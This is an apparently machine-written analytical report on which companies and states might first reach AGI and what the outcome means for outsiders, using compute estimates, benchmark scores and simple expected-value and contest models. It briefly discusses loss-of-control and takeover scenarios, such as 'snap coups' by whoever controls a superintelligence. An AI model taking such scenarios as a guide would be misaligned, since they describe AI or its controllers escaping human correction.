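# Who could win a race to artificial general intelligence, and whether the winner matters to everyone else

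## What the question asks and how an outsider's stake can be measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies, most of them American and some Chinese, are trying to build it, and the governments of both countries treat the outcome as a matter of national power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many researchers now expect AGI within a decade and that a few hold that it has already arrived. The paper also quotes Donald Trump on the stakes: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

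Most people live in neither the United States nor China, and very few people in those countries help build AI. The rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it, as Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*. But having little say does not by itself give outsiders a stake in who wins. Someone whose life AGI will drastically change may still have no reason to prefer one competitor over another.

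### What the competitors are trying to build

Researchers use "cognitive work" to mean work with information, such as writing, programming or analysing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all such tasks. A system could therefore qualify without being able to do physical work such as bricklaying.

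There are other definitions of AGI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight. One requires only human-level performance at most economically valuable work, while a stricter one requires matching the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use.

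The competitors also partly decide what counts as winning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on rival claims about AGI, argues that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a working definition fitted to their own plans. If so, one company could announce that it had won while its rivals denied that anyone had. An outsider would do better to ignore the announcement and ask what the system can do and who directs it.

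Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term therefore describes impact rather than ability. One of his more detailed tests is whether AI could do the tasks in most full-time jobs that existed in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. AI could also qualify as transformative without being general, for instance through a dramatic leap in surveillance. This matters here because a government could gain a great deal of power over other people from AI that is exceptional at only a few things.

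Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of frogs or fieldmice. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each generation speeds up work on the next. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

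The main physical input to AI development is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Analysts often count it in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides a chip's peak number of operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Compute is a useful first guide to who is in contention because chips are easier to count than ideas, but it is only a guide. Epoch AI also treats as frontier developers some organisations with fewer chips whose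 models are globally competitive, including the leading Chinese laboratories.

### Two races and several ways to win

People use "the AI race" to mean both a race between companies and a race between states. Private firms do most of the building. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The race between states is partly rhetoric and planning. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, saying that the actual race to AGI is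 mostly between American companies (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

The two races can have different winners. Segal describes how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. In China, by contrast, he sees the Communist Party as firmly in command of the country's technology firms. An "American win" might therefore give control of AGI to the US government or to a company that the government cannot fully direct.

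The governments also haven't settled what they would be winning. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, finds three competing aims. A government that wants a military advantage will guard its best systems closely, even from friendly countries. One that wants economic primacy will want to sell them widely, and one that wants a sphere of influence will trade access for allegiance. The same winner with the same technology could therefore shut a third country out, sell to it, or make it a client state, depending on which aim it pursues.

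To measure an outsider's stake, this report defines the winner as whoever first has AGI, together with any state able to direct its use. Outsiders may feel the consequences at once or much later. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment and its measurable effects on society. American factories took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

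### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider is a person, firm or state that neither builds frontier AI (AI at or near the highest capability yet reached) nor governs a company that does. Outsiders have very little else in common.

Middle powers, states with substantial economies and institutions but no frontier developer under their control, are the best-placed outsiders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the term is contested. Leicht uses it as shorthand for the G20 without the United States and China. Many middle powers are American allies. An alliance may improve their terms of access, but they are still outsiders because they depend on others' decisions.

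Low-income countries have less to bargain with. Some have been moving their workers into skilled digital services, and Leicht expects AI to disrupt that kind of work.

Ordinary citizens of the winning country are outsiders too, so an American could in principle do badly out of an American win. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to subvert the existing political and military authorities. They also report an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about a slower danger. Rulers of oil states can neglect their people because their wealth comes from oil, and rulers who can draw their wealth from AI workers might come to do the same.

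### A formula for the stake

An outsider has a stake in who wins only if its prospects differ from one winner to another. The formula below is a device for exposition and not a result from the literature. It gives V, the outsider's expected outcome under a given winner:

**V = c[dD + (1 − d)S] + (1 − c)L**

- c is the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI.
- d is the chance that, if it does, its lead becomes lasting dominance.
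- D is the outsider's outcome under that dominance.
- S is the outsider's outcome if the technology spreads to others instead.
- L is the outcome after loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop the systems they built.

The outsider's stake in the choice between winners A and B is V(A) − V(B). If it is negative, the outsider should prefer B. Two outsiders can easily have stakes of opposite sign, since an ally of one winner may be an enemy of the other.

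This example uses invented scores from 0 to 100, with L at 0 whoever wins. If A won, the outsider would get 50 from dominance (D) and 60 from spread (S), compared with 20 and 50 if B won. The last row of the table gives B the same D and S as A, so that the two winners differ only in how likely they are to keep control.

| Case | c | d | V(A) | V(B) | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control likely, dominance an even chance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 31.5 | 18 |
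| Control unlikely | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Control likely, dominance unlikely | 0.9 | 0.05 | 53.55 | 43.65 | 9.9 |
| Same D and S, but A is more careful | A 0.9, B 0.6 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 33 | 16.5 |

When control becomes unlikely, the outsider's stake in who wins falls from 18 to 2, but the outsider is no safer. Its prospects under A drop by 44 points, and who wins makes almost no difference to it. An outsider can therefore have a small stake in who wins and a very large stake in whether anyone races at all.

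The chance of dominance, d, affects the stake differently. In the first three rows, A is better than B by 30 points under dominance and by 10 under spread, so the stake is c × (10 + 20d). Making dominance very unlikely roughly halves the stake. This assumes that the winner's character matters more when the outsider has no alternative to the winner. That seems reasonable, but if the gap were larger under spread, making dominance less likely would raise the stake.

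In the last row the winners would treat the outsider identically, but the stake is still 16.5, nearly as large as in the first row, so care can matter as much as values. Care can also outweigh values. In the first row A is the better master and the better neighbour, but if A cut corners and its chance of keeping control fell below about 0.57 while B's stayed at 0.9, the outsider should prefer B.

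The formula leaves out harm done before anyone wins. Rendall and colleagues count war between the competitors among the dangers of the race, and such a war could harm outsiders too. The formula also treats c and d as separate, though a single cause may affect both. An intelligence explosion, for example, would probably make a lead harder to overtake and the AI harder to control. S also depends partly on what the outsider does. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

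### Where the main views disagree

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Their paper ends with a call for international coordination, so it is not a neutral survey, but its categories are useful because each doctrine amounts to a different guess about c and d.

According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals and remain dominant, because automated AI research would make even a small lead grow faster than anyone could close it. A further assumption is that the winner can keep its AI under control. Under the doctrine, then, c and d are both high. If each is 0.9, the invented outcomes above give a stake of about 25, the largest so far.

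Adherents of the extinction doctrine mostly accept this account of how fast and how far AI will advance, but they disagree with the dominance doctrine about control. They expect someone to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it reliably pursue its operators' goals, and they think no one could recover control afterward. This view implies a low c and a stake close to the 2 in the table's second row.

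Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many or most human tasks without ending the system of separate states or the basic structure of the economy. In the formula, this means c is close to 1 and d is close to 0, so the stake is about 10. All of it comes from the difference between the two winners in a world where the technology has spread.

Real people do not fit into just one of these categories, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under all three. He has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. He has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, including through misuse, at 10 to 25%. One of his essays describes AI transforming science and work while leaving the geopolitical order largely intact. These views need not conflict, because someone can give real weight to several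 futures at once. Such a position can be described by giving each future a probability, but not by assigning the person to one doctrine.

The replacement doctrine is the loosest of the three. It covers both people who think AGI is decades away and people who expect nearly all jobs to disappear. For a country that depends on exporting office work, S differs greatly between these two views. The extinction doctrine likewise includes futures in which people survive under permanent subjugation, although it treats these as about as grave as extinction.

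A more serious gap for an outsider is that the doctrines mainly concern what AI will do, and much less who will have it. They treat control as a problem the technology poses to everyone, although one developer may take more care than another. Two adherents of the dominance doctrine could also agree on every probability but disagree completely about whether life would be better under the dominance of Washington, Beijing or a company.

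## The companies that could get there first

How much the winner matters to everyone else depends partly on who could win. Few companies could, because a serious contender needs a great deal of compute and the money to keep renewing it. It also needs research staff who can find new methods, a model already near the frontier, and AI that speeds up the company's research. It must also be trying to build AGI, since a rich technology company may have the means but prefer to use its chips to sell advertising.

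A company has to keep adding chips to stay in contention. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rival that matched OpenAI at the end of 2023 and added nothing would have had about a seventeenth of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025.

A strong current model earns money for its successor and helps write its successor's code, so a developer that falls far behind loses both income and speed. This makes it hard for a newcomer to overtake the leaders, though one with a better idea could in theory do it. Money alone is not enough to reach the frontier. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from about the start of 2026, called Meta's Llama 4 model "a bust".

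### Why cost keeps the field small

A 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. It included any group trying to build AGI, regardless of its resources. Few of them could afford to compete at the frontier today, and a simple model shows why high costs leave so few competitors.

Economists call a race of this kind an all-pay contest: every entrant pays, but only the winner collects. Let the prize be worth 1. A team that invests x while its rivals together invest y wins with probability

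**p = a × x / (b + x + y)**

Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. If each unit of investment costs the team k, it breaks even on average when p = kx, which happens when x + y = a/k − b. The team should expect to lose money if total investment in the race, including its own, exceeds this ceiling.

Suppose two teams both have a = 0.6 and b = 2, but one pays 0.10 per unit of investment and the other pays 0.12. Their ceilings are 4 and 3. If each wants above all to win, and invests as much as it can without expecting a loss, the team with lower costs invests 4 and wins with probability 0.4. The other team, whose costs are 20% higher, would then expect to lose money on any investment, so it stays out. With more teams, only those tied for the highest ceiling take part.

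The model also helps explain why more than one company is in the race. If the cheaper team cares about profit rather than victory, it invests less and leaves room for others. In the example, it would invest only 0.83, while its rival would invest 2.17 and become more likely to win. A company that badly wants AGI can outspend a more efficient one that mainly wants a good return. Developers also make money by selling models that fall short of AGI. This second prize raises the ceilings and draws more investment into the race, but it isn't enough by itself to keep the weaker team in the race if both teams can expect the same one.

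The model assumes that teams know their own costs and chances, and that nobody funds an expected loss. Investors may be wrong about the chances, and they have so far tolerated losses. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

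Anthropic is closer to breaking even. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion that quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described how the cost of the race was pushing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI towards selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed to do so in October. Google and Meta can draw on advertising revenue instead, so they can wait for returns even if outside investors are impatient.

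### Compute, owned and rented

Epoch AI's latest estimates of how much compute each leading American developer uses are for December 2025. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
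| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly parent company |

The ranges overlap so much that DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. The evidence also varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted that into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave nearly the same answer. The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a wider gap than the capacity figures do, although Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have expanded late in the year.

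The estimates are also a year old in a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would be roughly level by the end of 2026, with 5 to 6 gigawatts each. Companies also use some of their compute for purposes other than pursuing AGI. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and running its products for customers.

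FutureSearch ranked the same five companies on compute at about the same date as Epoch AI, but in a very different order, with xAI second, OpenAI fourth and Anthropic last. The rankings differ mainly because they treat ownership differently. FutureSearch gave weight to the chips a company controls and plans to add, and marked down OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on other companies' chips. Epoch AI estimated how much compute each laboratory actually had running.

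Owning chips makes computing cheaper. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 chip costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip, and DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind may get the same computing for less than half of what a company renting it would pay. In the contest model, this means a much lower k and so a higher ceiling. Companies that rent also have to pay market prices when they need computing quickly. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its third-quarter loss.

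But a laboratory inside a larger company has to compete for chips with the rest of the company. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and devoted around half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. Epoch AI's figure in the table is based on that share. Meta also needs chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

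SpaceXAI shows how far a parent company's priorities can diverge from a race to AGI. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone came to about half of the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI has been expanding Colossus 2, so it is still in the race, but it now also supplies compute to one of the leaders.

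### Whose models lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, the highest yet, and then found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that a month earlier the top score had been 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166. Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Argon's 8-point gap to the new record is about seven months of progress. Google has since released two newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon.

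Gaps of two or three points between models mean little. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by October Epoch AI had it at 169. Lee also found that the models' ranking depended on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, but an older Claude model, Fable 5.1, stayed ahead of it in software engineering.

Other testers agree on the top two but not on their order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% on GDPx, a SemiAnalysis benchmark of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and AI research. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first four places, and Google's best model came fifth with 10.9%. On the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, Fable 5.2 came first with 65 and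 GPT-6.2 Astra came second. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That expense would be noticeable to a developer running thousands of experiments.

Meta and SpaceXAI are further back, though perhaps not as far as their reputations suggest. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives AI agents 50 professional tax assignments. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Meta's Muse Wonder passed 6%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 passed 5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. The test is narrow and the differences are small, so the results do not make Meta a leader. But they do put Meta, whose previous model flopped, back in the same range as OpenAI on one kind of work.

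Nobody has stayed in front for long. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Such short leads make unreleased models a serious problem for any public ranking. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone but reserves its twin, Mythos 5.2, which lacks the same safeguards, for vetted groups. Google let partners use Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before the public could. Developers also have models that nobody outside has tried. If one developer holds its best model back for four months while a rival releases at once, their public order could easily be the reverse of the true one. The first AGI may therefore work for months inside the company that built it before it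 appears in any ranking. Safeguards also distort rankings, since the filters on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lower their scores by blocking some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, as Kan and colleagues note.

### Staff and AI that does research

Outsiders have much weaker evidence about research staff. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic first for talent and OpenAI second, citing Anthropic's low attrition and a "massive talent exodus" at OpenAI. Such rankings are judgements about reputation and morale, and they can go out of date in a few months. Meta has tried to catch up with very large pay offers and a $15 billion deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, a data company.

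FutureSearch also ranked Anthropic first at using AI to speed up its own research, because its programmers were already getting more done with its coding tool, Claude Code. Google had the best average rank across the five criteria, but the forecast picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026 because it expected talent and research automation to matter most. That has held up well so far. Anthropic, which the forecast ranked last for both data and compute, shared the top of the ECI in November.

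It is harder to judge how much the best models can speed up research. Anthropic used Fable 5.2 to produce a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Mowshowitz also quotes Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI, who calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven.

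Epoch AI tested this unevenness by giving six models realistic tasks from its staff's jobs, with about the same context as a new hire would get. In the October round, the best models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that this newer pair also fell short of the standard for an employee. Designing and interpreting experiments is a large part of what AI researchers do, so on this evidence the leading developers have AI that does much of the work of research but still depends on people to decide what is worth trying. The first developer to close that gap may pull ahead of rivals with more chips.

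### The Chinese developers

The main Chinese contenders are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu (which makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad), and two much larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance. DeepSeek has said since it began that its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's management has named the same goal. Their shared weakness is compute, partly because American export controls limit sales of the best chips to China.

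Moonshot shows that a developer can build a competitive model with relatively little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It estimates, with much less certainty, that xAI used about 120 times as many for Grok 4, released four months earlier. Yet the two models scored 145 and 147 on the ECI. Either Moonshot had found far more efficient methods, or following takes much less computation than leading, since a follower knows what works and can train on a leader's outputs (distillation). Kimi scored about the same as a Google model from seven months earlier, which is consistent with both explanations.

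More recent tests put the Chinese developers a similar distance behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. It scores 160 against the leaders' 171, about what the best closed models scored six or seven months earlier. In Epoch AI's workplace tests, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost completely closed, but it was describing 2025. DeepSeek stands out for its low price. Its V4.1 Flash was the only model from outside OpenAI that no other model beat on both score and cost on GDPx, and only at the cheapest end of the range.

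The five differ in their ability to keep paying for development. Alibaba has its online shops and a cloud business, and ByteDance has advertising revenue from TikTok and its Chinese sister app. ByteDance is the hardest to assess because it sells its main models mostly within China, where Western testers see less of them. Moonshot and Zhipu depend far more on investors and on sales of their models, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. To arrive first, any of them would have to do more than copy the leaders, because copying can bring a developer close to the frontier cheaply but not past it. A Chinese company would most likely win through a new method that needs much less compute, or because the American leaders ran out of money or met a technical obstacle.

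### Cloud companies and start-ups

Amazon and Microsoft have far more resources than DeepSeek. Amazon spent $77 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its cash flow, according to a headline cited in *AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy in a mouse* (Linford, 2026). Both companies have also set up their own teams to pursue AGI or superintelligence. Epoch AI says it does not know how much compute those teams have, but that it could be a lot.

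So far, Amazon and Microsoft have mostly supplied other contenders. Anthropic may have been using more than half of the capacity of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Microsoft has been one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing power, and it sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. Since the two renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, Microsoft no longer shares that revenue with OpenAI. It earns money from frontier models without building them, which must weaken the case for spending heavily to compete. Either company could join the leaders by keeping more of its chips for itself, but it would have to give up paying customers and recruit or buy a research staff to match the leaders'.

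Mistral, in Paris, has the aim and the staff to build AGI but not the scale. In October it released the trillion-parameter Large 4 for anyone to download, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). None of its models is among the top seven in Surge AI's tax test, which are all American. Mistral matters more as a supplier for European governments that want one of their own than as a contender to reach AGI first.

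Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence without selling lesser products along the way. In terms of the contest model, the company has given up the second prize, so its investors have to believe it can win the first. Because it releases no models, outsiders cannot use public benchmarks to judge its progress. It may or may not be close to a new method, but a start-up without sales would still need someone else's chips to turn a discovery into AGI.

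Thinking Machines, another start-up, releases models. Its Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. Inkling 2 Mini is a small model, so the comparison exaggerates how far behind the company is, but there is no sign yet of a competitive large model from the company.

### The contenders compared

| Contender | Main strength | Main weakness | Chance of being first |
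|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model level with the best; probably the most compute in 2025 | Heavy losses; rented chips | Among the highest |
| Anthropic | Model level with the best; strong at automating research | Rented chips, some of them from rivals | Among the highest |
| Google DeepMind | Cheap in-house chips and a rich parent | Models a step behind; shares chips with Google's other businesses | Close behind |
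| Meta | Money and chips | Recovering from a failed model | Outside chance |
| SpaceXAI | Builds data centres very fast | Weaker models; rents chips to a rival | Outside chance |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Large businesses to pay for research | Restricted access to the best chips | Outside chance |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | Good results from little compute | Months behind; restricted access to the best chips | Outside chance, probably through a new method |
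| Amazon, Microsoft | Enormous cloud capacity | Mainly supply other contenders | Low unless they change course |
| Mistral | Capable staff; European backing | Too little compute and money | Very low |
| Safe Superintelligence | Free to pursue one goal | No sales; progress unknown | Low, but very uncertain |

The right-hand column is a judgement based on the evidence above, and it could change within a year. A company would most likely drop out of the table for financial reasons. Axios put OpenAI's long-term obligations to other technology companies at more than $1.4 trillion, and Fortune reported about $895 billion in spending commitments at Anthropic. If revenue stopped growing, either company might have to sell itself to a richer one, and its staff and models would then strengthen a different contender. Its suppliers, several of which are also contenders, would suffer too.

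The list could also shrink if the same two companies keep succeeding. Together they probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration because the chip industry might not keep up. Long before they reached 80%, a start-up or a second-rank laboratory would find it hard to rent enough chips to compete.

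A cheaper way to build AI would have the opposite effect, because it would lower the cost of entry for everyone who learned of it. The leading companies are trying to keep what they learn secret. *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic sealed off Claude's reasoning so that other developers could not train on it. If such measures work, companies that have kept up by copying will fall further behind, and those with their own ideas will be easier to identify.

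## Which states are competing, and how large the American lead is

Every company with a realistic chance of building AGI first is American or Chinese, which puts the United States and China ahead of all other states. But a state gains little from a company it can't direct. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the British government can't decide what it builds.

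### How a state can compete

A government can compete in five ways. It can host the leading companies, which gives it tax revenue and the power to regulate them. It can fund them and steer their work. It can control what they need, above all chips and electricity, and keep it from rivals. It can take over a company. Or it can run its own project, as the US government did when it built the atomic bomb.

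The United States mainly hosts AI companies and controls access to the inputs they need. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, while private investors have paid for most American AI research. It has less control over the companies. The Pentagon punished Anthropic during their dispute over military uses, but it did not take the company over. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms and their investors have in turn shaped AI policy under both Biden and Trump, and how several of Trump's AI advisers came from those firms.

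China's government does more to steer AI development. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that state policy and state capital support the spread of Chinese open-weight models abroad. The committee wants to restrict those models, so it is not a neutral source, but others also describe strong state involvement. Segal points to a policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the Chinese army. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang adds that the heads of Chinese AI companies remember how regulators turned on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, in 2020.

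Even so, China has not taken over its AI companies or started a visible national AGI project. Such a project would need to pool the country's compute, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do that. Both governments therefore still depend on companies to build AGI, though Beijing can direct its companies more easily.

### How far ahead American models are

In November 2026 Wang estimated that the leading American developers were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute have both measured the gap directly, and the British results appear in Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gives another estimate in an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Stanford's AI Index gives the gap as a percentage, according to Caixin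 Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, November 2026 | Leading developers in each country | 6–9 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average; range 4–14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
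| DeepSeek, April 2026 | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| McGuire, summer 2026 | China's position after Kimi K3 | 6–8 months |
| Stanford, April 2026 | Best models in each country | 2.7% |

DeepSeek's own figure is the outlier among the estimates in months, mostly because of the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the questions, but neither helps the model on a test the developer has never seen.

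Percentages make the gap look smaller for a different reason. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam and estimates both the ability of each model, θ, and the difficulty of each task, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI rates models on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 13 times better. If DeepSeek's model solved half the tasks in a test, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93%, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easier test where DeepSeek's model solved 90%, the same difference in ability would produce a gap of about 9 points, because GPT-5.5 should solve about 99%. A gap of 2.7% is therefore compatible with a lag of many months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the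 gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford had given a lower figure in April.

Measuring the lead in months can also be misleading, because the number of months can shrink when the leaders speed up, even if the followers are no closer in ability. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points since January. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. The lag was only four months because the leaders had recently improved unusually quickly.

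The date of the comparison matters as well. The gap is smallest just after a strong Chinese release, and in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American cushion might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further and wrote that China had caught up, as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* K3 did come third on the Artificial Analysis index. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

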